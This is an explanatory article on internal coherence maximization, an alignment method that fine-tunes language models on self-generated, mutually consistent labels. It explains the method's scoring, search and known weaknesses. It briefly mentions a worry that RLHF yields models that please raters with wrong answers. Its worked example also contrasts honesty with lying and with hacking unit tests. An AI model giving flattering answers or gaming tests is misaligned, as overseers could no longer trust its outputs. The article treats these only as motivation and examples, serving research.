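# Unsupervised elicitation by internal coherence maximization

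## The problem the method addresses and where it came from

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) fine-tunes a language model on labels that the model itself has produced. Given a set of unlabeled examples, such as a thousand claims that may be true or false, it searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict. The model then trains on those labels as it would on labels from a person. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* for tasks that people cannot demonstrate or judge reliably. ICM is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

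### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The result, called a pretrained model or base model, can continue almost any document, but it isn't a good assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of an answer, because many documents are lists of questions.

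A pretrained language model needs a second stage of training, called post-training, to become useful. This stage usually relies on people in two ways. First, they write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample requests, and developers fine-tune the model on them, meaning they continue its training on this smaller, more focused dataset. Second, raters read two answers to the same request and mark the better one, which produces a preference label. Raters are slow and training needs a great many judgments, so developers use the preference labels to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers roughly as the raters would. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, traces RLHF's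 formal outline to the 2022 InstructGPT model, which combined the same components.

RLHF works well as long as human raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could say with much confidence whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A reward model trained on raters' guesses will reproduce those guesses.

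A model trained to imitate human demonstrations also learns people's misconceptions. Training on human ratings favors whatever looks right to the rater, so it doesn't correct errors that raters miss and can encourage more of them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) attributed these problems to the training objective rather than the model's ability, so they doubted that larger models alone would fix them. In their blog summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen and colleagues worry that RLHF might produce models whose answers please people even when the answers are wrong.

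Developers could restrict a model to claims that people can check. *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, a companion post by one of the 2022 paper's authors, explains that such a model would lose much of what would make a very capable system worth having, but that a model that goes beyond checkable claims may output falsehoods that nobody catches. Automatic checking helps with some tasks, such as mathematics problems where a computer can compare an answer with a known solution, but Wen and colleagues note that most tasks have no such check.

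### The premise of elicitation

ICM is based on the idea that people may not need to supply the answers. To predict text well, a model has to learn a good deal about what the text describes. The companion post argues that tracking truth in particular should help, because accurate statements tend to appear together, so a model that recognizes whether a passage is accurate will predict the rest of it better. Burns and colleagues similarly reason that a model that can write a complicated program plausibly also contains information about whether the program follows the user's instructions.

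If that is right, the model already distinguishes true from false answers and helpful from unhelpful ones, and post-training only has to get it to apply those distinctions. This is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching. Unsupervised elicitation does it using unlabeled examples of the task, with no correct answers from outside the model.

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) assumes that a model already has the relevant ability before post-training, but the evidence for this is indirect. Wen and colleagues cite work in which base models solve at least as many problems as their post-trained versions when each model gets enough attempts per problem. This suggests the ability is already there, but it is weaker evidence that a model can identify which of its attempts is correct, which is closer to what ICM needs.

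TruthfulQA is a benchmark (a standard test set) about common misconceptions, which Wen and colleagues recast as a series of true-or-false judgments. One example gives the question "What are some cities that get less rainfall than Boston?" and the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. It ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model has to fill in True or False, which is the label. The golden label is the benchmark's own reference answer for the same item. ICM does not use golden labels, but researchers need them to grade the result and to train a comparison model that shows how well a model can do the task with a full answer key. Human labels, in this literature, are the judgments of ordinary annotators, often a single person per example, and they can be wrong.

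There are two ways to use labeled examples. One is to put them in the prompt before a new question, so that the model continues the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting when there are only a handful of examples, and many-shot prompting when there are as many as fit (160 for one of the datasets here). The other is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

Whether elicitation can work without labels depends on salience, meaning how readily the model picks up some feature of the examples as what the labels describe. Claims about rainfall, for example, differ in length, in tone, in whether they mention California, and in whether they are correct, and nothing in an unlabeled set marks correctness as the feature that matters. If correctness stands out to the model, labels that are consistent with one another will probably reflect it. Wen and colleagues give a counterexample: someone's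 private fondness for poems about the sun would never surface, because it isn't salient to the model.

### Earlier methods

Training a model on its own guesses is an old technique. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a neural network on unlabeled images by treating the class it rated most probable for each image as the true class. The network still needed some real labels, and Lee's experiments used between 100 and 3,000 labeled handwritten digits.

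The main precursor of ICM, contrast-consistent search (CCS), dropped real labels from training altogether. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022. CCS ignores what the model writes and works from its activations, the numbers that arise inside the network as it processes a text. The input is a set of yes-no questions. From each question $q_i$ CCS builds two statements, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" statements and the average "No" activation from the "No" statements, so that the bare difference between the two words drops out. A probe, here a small linear classifier, then turns each activation into a probability $p$ that the statement is true. Training picks the probe that minimizes the following loss, averaged over the questions:

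$$\left[p(x_i^+) - \left(1 - p(x_i^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2$$

The first term encourages consistency by pushing the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term encourages confidence by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities toward 0. The second term wouldn't be enough alone, because the probe could then set both probabilities to 0. Training the probe produces a direction in activation space that sorts statements, including new ones, into two groups, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

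CCS does not reveal which side means "true", because replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the loss of a perfectly consistent probe unchanged. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the golden labels and reported the better one, which someone without golden labels could not do. They also suggested that one could in principle identify the sides by joining two statements that landed on opposite sides with "and". One of the two statements is false, so the joint statement is false, and the side it lands on should be the false side. This works only if the model handles such conjunctions properly.

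CCS also makes a more basic assumption, that the feature its probe finds will be truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains why this may not hold. Subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the paired statements, but the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. Critics had already raised this objection in 2023, and Wen and colleagues present the mutual predictability of labels as their answer to it.

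Weak-to-strong generalization, the other recent precursor, still used supervision but made it deliberately poor. In 2023 Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker predecessor. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of this approach in which one ignores the weak supervisor. It is presumably no accident that Collin Burns, first author of both the CCS and the weak-to-strong papers, also co-authored the ICM paper.

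### The ICM paper

Jiaxin Wen and twelve coauthors published internal coherence maximization (ICM) in June 2025. Eight of the thirteen worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One was independent, and the others came from Schmidt Sciences, Constellation, New York University and George Washington University. Their central claim is that a base model judges truthfulness and mathematics as well with its own ICM labels as with golden labels, and judges helpfulness better with its own labels than with crowdsourced human labels.

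The paper was substantially revised in January 2026. The first version used two smaller Anthropic models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for its commercial-scale experiments. The revision adds the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet, a variant of ICM for datasets too large to fit in a prompt, and comparisons with CCS and with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Reward-model figures from the two versions therefore shouldn't be treated as results of the same experiment.

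The companion post explains that CCS deliberately avoided the model's outputs, because a pretrained model essentially predicts what people would write, and people are unreliable. ICM does use outputs, namely the probabilities the model gives to words such as True and False, so the same objection applies to it. Its labels might track what people would say is true rather than what is true. On a benchmark where human opinion and the truth agree, accuracy scores could not distinguish the two.

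Reading activations would not entirely remove the difficulty. The same post suggests that the "truth-like" features in current models probably amount to little more than what a human would call true, and that only future, superhuman models are likely to differ. Burns and colleagues also caution that tests on present-day models may make elicitation look easier than it will be for knowledge that no person has written down, because the pretraining text already contains human-level performance. A commenter on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* said their excitement about the method depended on how it fares when a model represents both what people want to hear and something else that it treats as true. This case is the motivation for the method, but it is harder to build a test for.

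The companion post still gives a reason to test the method on easy questions. A method that relies on human feedback stops working when people can no longer judge the answers, but for one that never uses human judgment, there isn't necessarily any fundamental difference between questions people can answer and questions they can't. Success on the first kind is therefore at least some evidence that the method would work on the second.

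"Unsupervised" here means that people don't supply the answer to each example. They still choose the examples, describe the task and write the rules about which labels contradict each other. Wen and colleagues say the algorithm does not do away with human input, because it gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

The method scores candidate sets of labels, searches for a set with a high score and uses that set for training. The score rises as each label becomes more predictable from the rest and falls with every contradiction. A thousand true-or-false claims allow $2^{1000}$ different labelings, too many to check one by one, so ICM begins with a few randomly labeled examples, often eight, and adds or revises labels one example at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, mostly early on, some that lower it. The finished labels then replace golden or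 human labels in a many-shot prompt, in fine-tuning or in building a reward model.

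## How a set of labels is scored

ICM scores a candidate set of labels with a single number, $U(D)$, where $D$ is the examples together with their labels. The score has no term for accuracy. The hope is that the correct labels will also score highest, but a useless set of labels can score higher even with ordinary numbers.

### Mutual predictability

Suppose a hundred claims have provisional labels. To measure how well one label fits with the rest, ICM writes a prompt that lists the other ninety-nine claims with their labels, followed by the remaining claim without its label. For TruthfulQA, each entry ends with "I think this Claim is" and the label, so the last entry stops after "is". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and ICM looks up the probability of the provisional label. If that label is True, a probability of 0.9 means it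 fits well with the other ninety-nine, while 0.1 means it fits badly.

ICM has the model predict each example's label from the other labels. In an illustration by Wen and colleagues, claims A and C are labeled True and claim B is labeled False. One prompt shows the labels for B and C and leaves A's open, another leaves B's open, and the last leaves C's open. Each label is the target in one prompt and part of the evidence in all the others. A wrong label will usually lower the score in both roles, because the model gives it a low probability and because it makes the other labels a little harder to predict.

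Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities from all these prompts:

$$P(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $N$ is the number of labeled examples and $P_\theta$ is the probability from the pretrained model. The backslash means "without", so the model predicts each example's label given all the other labeled examples.

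With natural logarithms, a label to which the model gives probability 1 contributes 0 to the sum, a label at 0.9 contributes about −0.11, and one at 0.5 contributes −0.69. $P(D)$ is therefore never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. Because of the logarithm, a very improbable label lowers the sum sharply. A single label at 0.01 contributes −4.6, about as much as 44 labels at 0.9.

$P(D)$ is a sum, not an average, so it tends to fall as the set grows. Four labels, each predicted with probability 0.9, give −0.42 and a thousand give −105, though the labels fit together equally well in both cases. Adding an example raises the sum only if the new label makes the existing labels easier to predict by enough to outweigh its own negative term.

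Mutual predictability differs from the joint probability of the labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) computes the joint probability by conditioning each label only on the labels before it.

Calculating $P(D)$ takes a lot of computation. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a single value requires one run of the model for every labeled example. The prompt for each run also has to contain all the other examples, so the amount of text the model can take in limits how many labels ICM can score together.

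The same layout works for different tasks, and in each the model only has to choose between True and False. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the claim is a worked solution, such as a calculation that ends with five pencils in each box. For Alpaca, the entry shows a user request and two responses, and the claim is "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) puts moral claims before the same closing words, for example that it is polite to quit a job without notice.

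Small details of the prompt, such as a space at the end, can change the probabilities. Llama models, which Wen and colleagues used for most of their experiments, normally treat a space and the word after it as one token, so when a prompt already ends in a space, the model shifts probability from words toward numbers. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is", which the model continues with Paris, but with a distance from Spain if a space is added at the end. They found a trailing space in the prompts of the published ICM code. Removing it improved accuracy slightly when the prompt held no examples, and more when it held a few examples with random labels. The published results may therefore be based on somewhat worse probabilities than the same models could have produced.

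A simpler score would measure the model's confidence in each answer separately. Wen and colleagues contrast their method with two other 2025 papers, by Zhao and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, which do this by minimizing label entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A model that is 95 percent sure of each of two incompatible claims would score well on both. Mutual predictability scores the labels as a group, because changing one label alters the probability of all the others. But it still partly rewards confidence in individual answers. If the model would call a claim true without seeing any examples, it will probably still do so after seeing ninety-nine, and that claim's term in $P(D)$ will be high largely because the model was already confident.

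### Logical consistency

A set of labels can score well on mutual predictability without tracking the task. Such a labeling is called degenerate, and the simplest case gives every example the same label. If every example in the prompt is labeled True, the model will tend to predict True for the last claim too, regardless of its content, because that continues the pattern. Labeling everything True can therefore produce a high $P(D)$. Wen and colleagues attribute this to artifacts of in-context learning, which are side effects of the way a model picks up patterns from its prompt.

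To close the loophole, ICM adds a few rules about which labels may stand together. The score uses an indicator $c$ that looks at two labeled examples at a time. Let $c_{ij}$ equal 1 if the labels of examples $i$ and $j$ break a rule and 0 if they don't. The inconsistency count is then

$$I(D) = \sum_{i,j=1}^{N} c_{ij}$$

and the total score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues instead describe $c$ as a function that checks whether two labels are consistent, and in the pseudocode for their large-scale variant, 1 means consistent. But they use the double sum to measure inconsistencies and subtract it from the score. If 1 meant consistent here, contradictions would raise the score, so $c$ has to be 1 for contradictory labels. The double sum also includes every pair in both orders, so as written it counts each contradiction twice.

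The factor $\alpha$ multiplies mutual predictability, so a larger $\alpha$ makes contradictions matter less. Wen and colleagues always start at 50 and sometimes lower it to 30 or 20. They report that a large $\alpha$ usually gives better labels but can make the search reject new labels too often. They choose the lower values based on how fast the search progresses, without using accuracy on validation data.

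For mathematics, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be labelled True if their final answers differ, so "5 + 5 = 8" and "5 + 5 = 10" cannot both be True. For TruthfulQA, according to the blog summary by Wen and colleagues, two different answers to the same question cannot both be correct. For comparisons, "A is better than B" excludes "B is better than A". The comparison rule applies to Alpaca and to a task in which the model judges which of two blog posts is more likely to be by a man. None of these rules requires knowing which answer is right, at least as Wen and colleagues state them.

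Shrivastava and colleagues describe how the rules work in practice, which differs in detail from the short statements. For Alpaca, each pair of responses produces two claims, one in each direction, and exactly one must be True. In mathematics, solutions with different final answers still cannot both be True, but solutions with the same final answer must also share a label. The added rule makes sense if "correct" means "has the right final answer". But the golden labels for GSM8K also take the intermediate steps into account, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step presumably counts as wrong, and the rule would then give it the same label as a sound solution.

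A more serious problem is that the rule in the blog summary can't be applied literally to TruthfulQA, where two differently worded answers to one question may both be correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Wen and colleagues instead grouped answers by their golden labels, requiring answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels match and opposite labels if they differ. Shrivastava and colleagues used the same scheme for comparison, but warned that it can leak information from the golden labels.

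Their example is a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its country's national government. Four of the listed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and all four have the same golden label. Under the scheme, all four must be labeled True or all four False. If the model is sure that one is wrong, the other three must be labeled False too, even if the model has no opinion on them. Four different cities also can't all be the biggest, so a prompt that labels them all True is implausible to the model and may get a lower mutual predictability, which favors False for the whole group. ICM isn't given the golden labels, but it uses groups of answers that were built from them, so "unsupervised" is not quite accurate on TruthfulQA.

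Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finer logical relations between examples would be difficult to work out, but say that simple constraints are enough in practice. They also suspect that mutual predictability enforces many looser, probabilistic relations that no short list of rules could capture. For instance, a claim about rainfall in Los Angeles makes some claims about the city's climate more or less plausible without strictly contradicting them.

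### Four claims about harmlessness

A small example from the paper, with two pairs of opposite claims, illustrates the whole calculation. Claim $x_1$ is "lying is more harmless than honesty", and $x_2$ is the reverse. Claim $x_3$ is "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", and $x_4$ is the reverse. Unit tests are automatic checks that a program should pass, and hacking them means passing without solving the problem. The sensible labels, in order, are False, True, False, True.

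Wen and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the ones below are invented. For simplicity, each of the four labels in a set has the same probability. $I(D)$ counts violations of the rule that two opposite claims cannot both be True, and the last column uses $\alpha = 50$.

| Labels for $x_1$ to $x_4$ | Invented probability per label | $P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
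| False, True, False, True (sensible) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| False, True, True, False (mixed) | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, False, True, False (inverted) | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |

Mutual predictability is needed to reject the mixed labeling. This labeling breaks no logical rule, since each pair has one True and one False, but it favors honesty in the first pair and cheating in the second. When the model predicts the label of $x_4$, the reversed claim $x_3$ in the prompt points to False, while the preference for honesty points to True. Because the evidence conflicts, the model can't predict the label with confidence, and the score is very low.

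With these numbers, however, labeling everything True scores higher than the sensible labeling (−14.3 versus −21.1). It contradicts itself on both pairs, and the double sum counts each contradiction twice, giving a penalty of 4. But mutual predictability lowers the sensible labeling's score by about 21 points and the all-True labeling's by only about 10, and that difference of nearly 11 is larger than the penalty. Reducing $\alpha$ to 30 or 20 doesn't change the order, although at 20 the two scores are nearly equal. The sensible labeling scores higher only when $\alpha$ is below about 18.5.

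The result doesn't depend on having only four claims. Take $N$ comparison claims in mirrored pairs, and let the model give each label probability $p$ under the sensible labeling and $q$ when every label is True. The all-True labeling breaks $N/2$ pairs, which count twice, so its penalty is $N$. It gets the higher score whenever

$$\alpha N \log q - N > \alpha N \log p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{q}{p} > e^{1/\alpha}$$

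$N$ cancels, so adding more claims of the same kind doesn't help. At $\alpha = 50$, the right-hand side is about 1.02, so if sensible labels have probability 0.90 each, the degenerate labeling needs only about 0.92 per label to score higher. At $\alpha = 20$, it needs about 0.95.

The table doesn't show whether real models clear that threshold. With only three examples in the prompt, a run of Trues would probably influence the model's predictions less than the table assumes, while with 160 examples it could influence them far more. The arithmetic fits a remark by Wen and colleagues that maximizing $U(D)$ during the search still leaves substantial inconsistencies. At their usual setting, a penalty of this size looks too weak to rule out degenerate labelings alone, although they present the consistency term as doing so. ICM also repairs contradictions directly as it adds labels, and that step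 seems to provide much of the protection. Comparisons clearly need some protection, because in a test without logical consistency, Wen and colleagues found that Alpaca labels almost always collapsed into a degenerate solution.

The penalty can be larger for math problems. If a problem has five solutions with five different answers, labeling them all True creates ten contradictory pairs, and the penalty is 4 per solution, compared with 1 per claim in a mirrored comparison. At $\alpha = 50$, the all-True labeling would need a probability of about 0.975 per label to score higher than sensible labels with a probability of 0.90 each.

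Labeling everything False is harder to rule out. The comparison rule, as Wen and colleagues state it, forbids only labeling both responses in a pair True, so the all-False labeling has no penalty and gets the best score in the table. Their worked example uses a stricter rule, without noting the change, that requires the two labels in each pair to differ. Under that rule, all-False has the same penalty as all-True and its score drops to −14.3, which is still better than the sensible labeling's score. The stricter rule is reasonable for comparisons if one response must be better than the other. Mathematics has no equivalent rule, because all the candidate solutions to a problem may be wrong. An all-False labeling of GSM8K therefore breaks no rule, and whether ICM avoids it depends on mutual predictability and on how the search proceeds.

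### Labels that are the wrong way round

The inverted labeling in the table marks lying as more harmless than honesty and cheating as more harmless than honest work. Its inconsistency count is zero, the same as for the sensible labels, because each pair has exactly one True. Swapping True and False throughout any set of comparisons still leaves one of each in every pair, so no rule about pairs can detect the swap. The same is true of TruthfulQA under the scheme that Shrivastava and colleagues describe, because answers with the same label still match and answers with opposite labels still differ.

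Mathematics is partly an exception. Suppose again that a problem has five solutions with different answers, one labeled True and four False. After the swap, four different answers are labeled True, which makes six contradictory pairs and adds 12 to $I(D)$. With only two solutions per problem, one right and one wrong, the swap adds nothing to $I(D)$. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the GSM8K test set has this form, while the training set has more candidates for each problem.

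Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has the same symmetry. ICM can break it through mutual predictability because its labels are ordinary words, and the model has learned from a huge amount of text how people tend to use words like "true", "better" and "harmless". In the four-claim example, Wen and colleagues assume that the model assigns a higher probability to the claims in favor of honesty and correct code being True together than to their being False together. In the table, this is the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 per label. For comparisons, only this prior knowledge of the words fixes the orientation. If the labels were "Group 1" and "Group 2", with no description of their meaning, the two orientations would be equally good.

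The examples in the prompt can also work against that prior sense. If the prompt is full of inverted labels, a model that follows its examples closely enough could learn that "True" marks the worse option, and the inverted labeling would then score almost as well as the sensible one. When Wen and colleagues started the search on TruthfulQA with entirely wrong labels, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the final accuracy fell only moderately. At least on that task, a few inverted examples at the start were not enough to invert the whole set.

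## How the search builds the labels

ICM looks for a good set of labels rather than the best one, because trying every possible labeling is impractical even for small datasets. Scoring a labeling takes one run of the model per example, so scoring all $2^{20}$ labelings of twenty examples would take about 21 million runs. With 256 examples, there are about $10^{77}$ labelings. The consistency rules don't reduce this number enough to make an exhaustive search practical. If the 256 examples are comparisons in mirrored pairs, and the two labels in each pair must differ, there are still $2^{128}$ labelings, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

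### Choosing an example and its label

The search, which Wen and colleagues call Algorithm 1, starts by picking a few examples at random, usually eight, and giving them random labels. It immediately repairs any contradictions among these labels. It then repeatedly draws an example, labels it, repairs any contradiction this causes, and decides whether to keep the result.

The search can draw an example that already has a label, so it can correct earlier mistakes. But it favors unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with a labeled one, for instance by making them 100 times as likely to be drawn. Suppose the dataset has 128 mirrored pairs and the eight starting examples come from different pairs. Their eight partners have a weight of 100 each and the other 248 examples have a weight of 1, so the next draw is a partner with probability 800/1,048, or about 76 percent. The search therefore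 tends to finish pairs it has started before starting new ones, and the consistency rules apply early.

To label the example, ICM puts all the other labeled examples in the prompt and picks the label the model gives the higher probability. This step has no randomness, whereas simulated annealing, the general search technique that inspired ICM, usually proposes random changes and then decides whether to keep them. Outside the repair step, ICM never tries the less probable label. This avoids many wasted proposals, but it also means the search cannot escape some bad labelings.

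### Repairing a contradiction

Suppose the search has labeled ten examples, and one of the random starting labels marked "5 + 5 = 8" as True. The search now draws "5 + 5 = 10", and the model predicts True. The new label is correct, but two different answers to the same problem can't both be True.

The table works through this case with invented probabilities and $\alpha = 50$. As before, $P(D)$ is mutual predictability, $I(D)$ counts each contradiction twice, and $U(D)$ is the total score.

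| "5 + 5 = 8" | "5 + 5 = 10" | Probability of the old label | Probability of the new label | Probability of each of the nine others | $P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | no label yet | 0.20 | – | 0.80 | −3.62 | 0 | −180.9 |
| True | True | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −4.67 | 2 | −235.4 |
| True | False | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −4.42 | 0 | −220.8 |
| False | False | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −4.67 | 0 | −233.4 |
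| False | True | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −1.67 | 0 | −83.7 |

Before deciding whether to keep the new label, ICM runs a repair procedure, Algorithm 2, which takes the contradictory pair, lists every combination of labels that the rules allow, and scores each one. Here the rule forbids only True and True, so there are three combinations to try. The best, in the last row, changes the old label to False and keeps the new one. ICM then compares the score with the one it had before drawing the example. The score has risen by about 97 points, so the search keeps both changes. If ICM had scored the new label before the repair, the score would have dropped from −180.9 to −235.4, and the search would almost certainly have rejected a correct label because of an old mistake.

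Which of the two labels changes depends on the other labels in the set. In the table, the nine other labels are mostly correct, so the correct combination is easier for the model to predict. If most of them were wrong in a way that made wrong sums look True, the same procedure could label "5 + 5 = 8" True and the correct sum False.

When there are several contradictions, the repair step draws one pair at a time, up to a fixed number of rounds. Wen and colleagues say this protects a correct new label even when it contradicts a group of wrong labels that agree with one another, because the search revisits the old labels before evaluating the new one. But the repair changes only two labels at a time and keeps a change only if the score rises, so a group of mutually supporting mistakes could survive if correcting any one of them alone lowers the score. The repair makes contradictions less common,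 but one can still survive if the contradictory pair scores higher than every permitted alternative. This could happen in a prompt full of Trues, where the model assigns a high probability to another True and the penalty for a contradiction is only 2 points.

### Accepting or rejecting the change

After the repair, the search calculates $\Delta$, the new score minus the old one. If $\Delta$ is positive, it accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the search tolerant of changes for the worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck with the first passable set of labels. The name "annealing" comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into a more orderly structure, and the temperature in ICM likewise falls as the search goes on:

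$$T = \max\left(T_{\min},\ \frac{T_0}{1 + \beta \ln n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the current step number. Wen and colleagues set the initial temperature $T_0$ to 10, the final temperature $T_{\min}$ to 0.01 and the cooling rate $\beta$ to 0.99. The temperature is therefore 10 at step 1, about 3.0 at step 10, 1.8 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000. Most of the cooling happens in the first ten steps, and the temperature falls slowly after that. Reaching 0.01 would take about $10^{438}$ steps, so the final temperature has no effect on any real run.

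The temperature matters because each new label adds a negative term to the score. If the label doesn't change the predictions for the other labels, $\Delta$ is that term multiplied by $\alpha$. The next table gives the chance of acceptance in that case, again with $\alpha = 50$.

| Probability of the new label | Change in score | Accepted at step 1 | Accepted at step 100 | Accepted at step 1,000 |
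|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.5 | 95% | 76% | 67% |
| 0.90 | −5.3 | 59% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.70 | −17.8 | 17% | 0.005% | below 0.0001% |

In a set of 100 labels that each have probability 0.850, adding a label at 0.90 leaves the sum of log-probabilities unchanged if it raises the others to about 0.851 on average. Whether it does depends on how much the model still gains from another example. The ninth example in a prompt probably clarifies the task a good deal, while the two-hundredth may add almost nothing.

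Under this rule, the search readily accepts labels that the model is sure of and accepts doubtful ones later. Shrivastava and colleagues suggested that this order may partly explain why ICM works, because labeling easy examples first gives the model better examples in the prompt for the hard ones.

The table also shows why reducing $\alpha$ helps a search that rejects too many labels. At $\alpha = 20$, a label with probability 0.90 lowers the score by 2.1 points instead of 5.3, and its chance of acceptance at step 100 rises from 5 to 31 percent. When few contradictions are involved, reducing $\alpha$ has much the same effect as raising the temperature.

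All of this follows from the published formula, but working code may differ from it. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) uses ICM to infer how people from a given country or political group would answer survey questions, and reports coherence scores between about 99 and 150. Log probabilities are never positive, so neither their sum nor their average could produce these scores. The code may instead subtract the log probability of the rejected label from that of the chosen one, which gives a positive number whenever the model gives the chosen label a higher probability. The reported scores don't show whether the code adds these differences up or averages them.

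Averaging the log probabilities instead of summing them would change the search considerably. Suppose the search adds a label with probability 0.60 to the same set of 100 labels at 0.85, and the other labels become no more probable. The summed score falls by 25.5 points, and at step 100 the search would almost never accept the label. An averaged score would fall by only 0.17 points, and the search would accept the label 91 percent of the time. Averaging would also give contradictions much more weight relative to the probabilities. Suppose a hundred mirrored comparisons have probability 0.90 each under sensible labels and 0.95 each when every label is True. With averaging, the all-True labeling would gain only 2.7 points from its higher probabilities and lose 100 from the 50 broken pairs, each counted twice. An averaged score would therefore easily block this degenerate labeling, which wins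 under the summed score. But averaging would also let in nearly every doubtful label, so the search would no longer put off the hard examples.

### Why the search starts with only a few labels

Wen and colleagues chose eight starting labels as a compromise between labeling no examples and labeling all of them. With no starting labels, the prompt contains no examples of the task, and the model performs close to chance. In preliminary tests, they labeled every example at the start, either at random or with the model's zero-shot predictions (those it makes with no examples in the prompt), and the search often got stuck on a poor set of labels.

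The way ICM proposes labels helps explain the trap. Suppose every example has a label, no labels contradict each other, and each label is already the more probable one given all the others. When the search draws an example again, the model predicts the example's current label, so nothing changes. Raising the temperature makes no difference, because temperature affects only whether the search accepts a proposed change, and none is proposed. Zero-shot predictions could easily lead to such a set of labels. If the model starts out calling most claims True, a prompt full of those labels will make it more likely to keep doing so.

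Random labels probably cause a different problem. A prompt with 250 random labels gives the model very little evidence of what separates True from False, so it may predict the next example's label poorly, and correcting one label still leaves 249 random ones in the prompt. Eight random labels can also mislead the model, but newer labels soon outnumber them.

Ignoring the initial repair, eight random True-or-False labels are all wrong in only one run in 256, but at least six are wrong in about one run in seven. Wen and colleagues compared random, golden and entirely wrong starting labels on TruthfulQA. For each kind of start, they put the finished labels in a many-shot prompt and measured accuracy on test questions. Entirely wrong starting labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Random ones did about as well on average as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. The researchers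 credit the repeated revisions, which can correct a few early mistakes as the set grows.

However, recovering from wrong initial labels is easier in this test because TruthfulQA's consistency groups come from the golden labels, and enforcing consistency within a group can correct several answers at once. In Alpaca, resolving a comparison fixes only that pair's two labels, so starting with mostly wrong labels could do more damage.

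One precaution is to run the search from several random seeds (different sets of random choices) and keep the labels with the highest score, as Mahbub and colleagues did. This doesn't require golden labels, but it improves accuracy only if higher-scoring labels are also more accurate. If one run ends in a degenerate labeling with a very high score, this rule will select it.

### The cost of a search

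Wen and colleagues found that when ICM labels 128 examples, it takes an average of 2.0 steps per label for Alpaca, 2.5 for TruthfulQA and 3.9 for the GSM8K mathematics problems. These averages include steps in which the search rejects a label or revises an old one. By the end of such a run, the temperature has fallen only to about 1.4 or 1.5.

The low count for Alpaca is a little surprising under the summed score. Helpfulness comparisons are hard, and the model's predictions are presumably uncertain for many of them, yet about half the steps add a label. Either each new label makes the others noticeably easier to predict, or the code accepts labels more readily than the published formula implies.

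A small number of steps doesn't make ICM cheap, because each step has to score the whole set again, and the cost per step rises as the set grows. If every example needed only one step, labeling $n$ examples would take

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

runs of the model. That is 8,256 runs for 128 examples, 32,896 for 256 and 500,500 for a thousand. Doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of runs. These figures are minimums. At two steps per label, as on Alpaca, the total for 256 examples is closer to 66,000, and every repair adds more because the search has to score each permitted combination of labels. The prompts also get longer as the set grows, so the amount of text the model has to process rises even faster than the number of runs.

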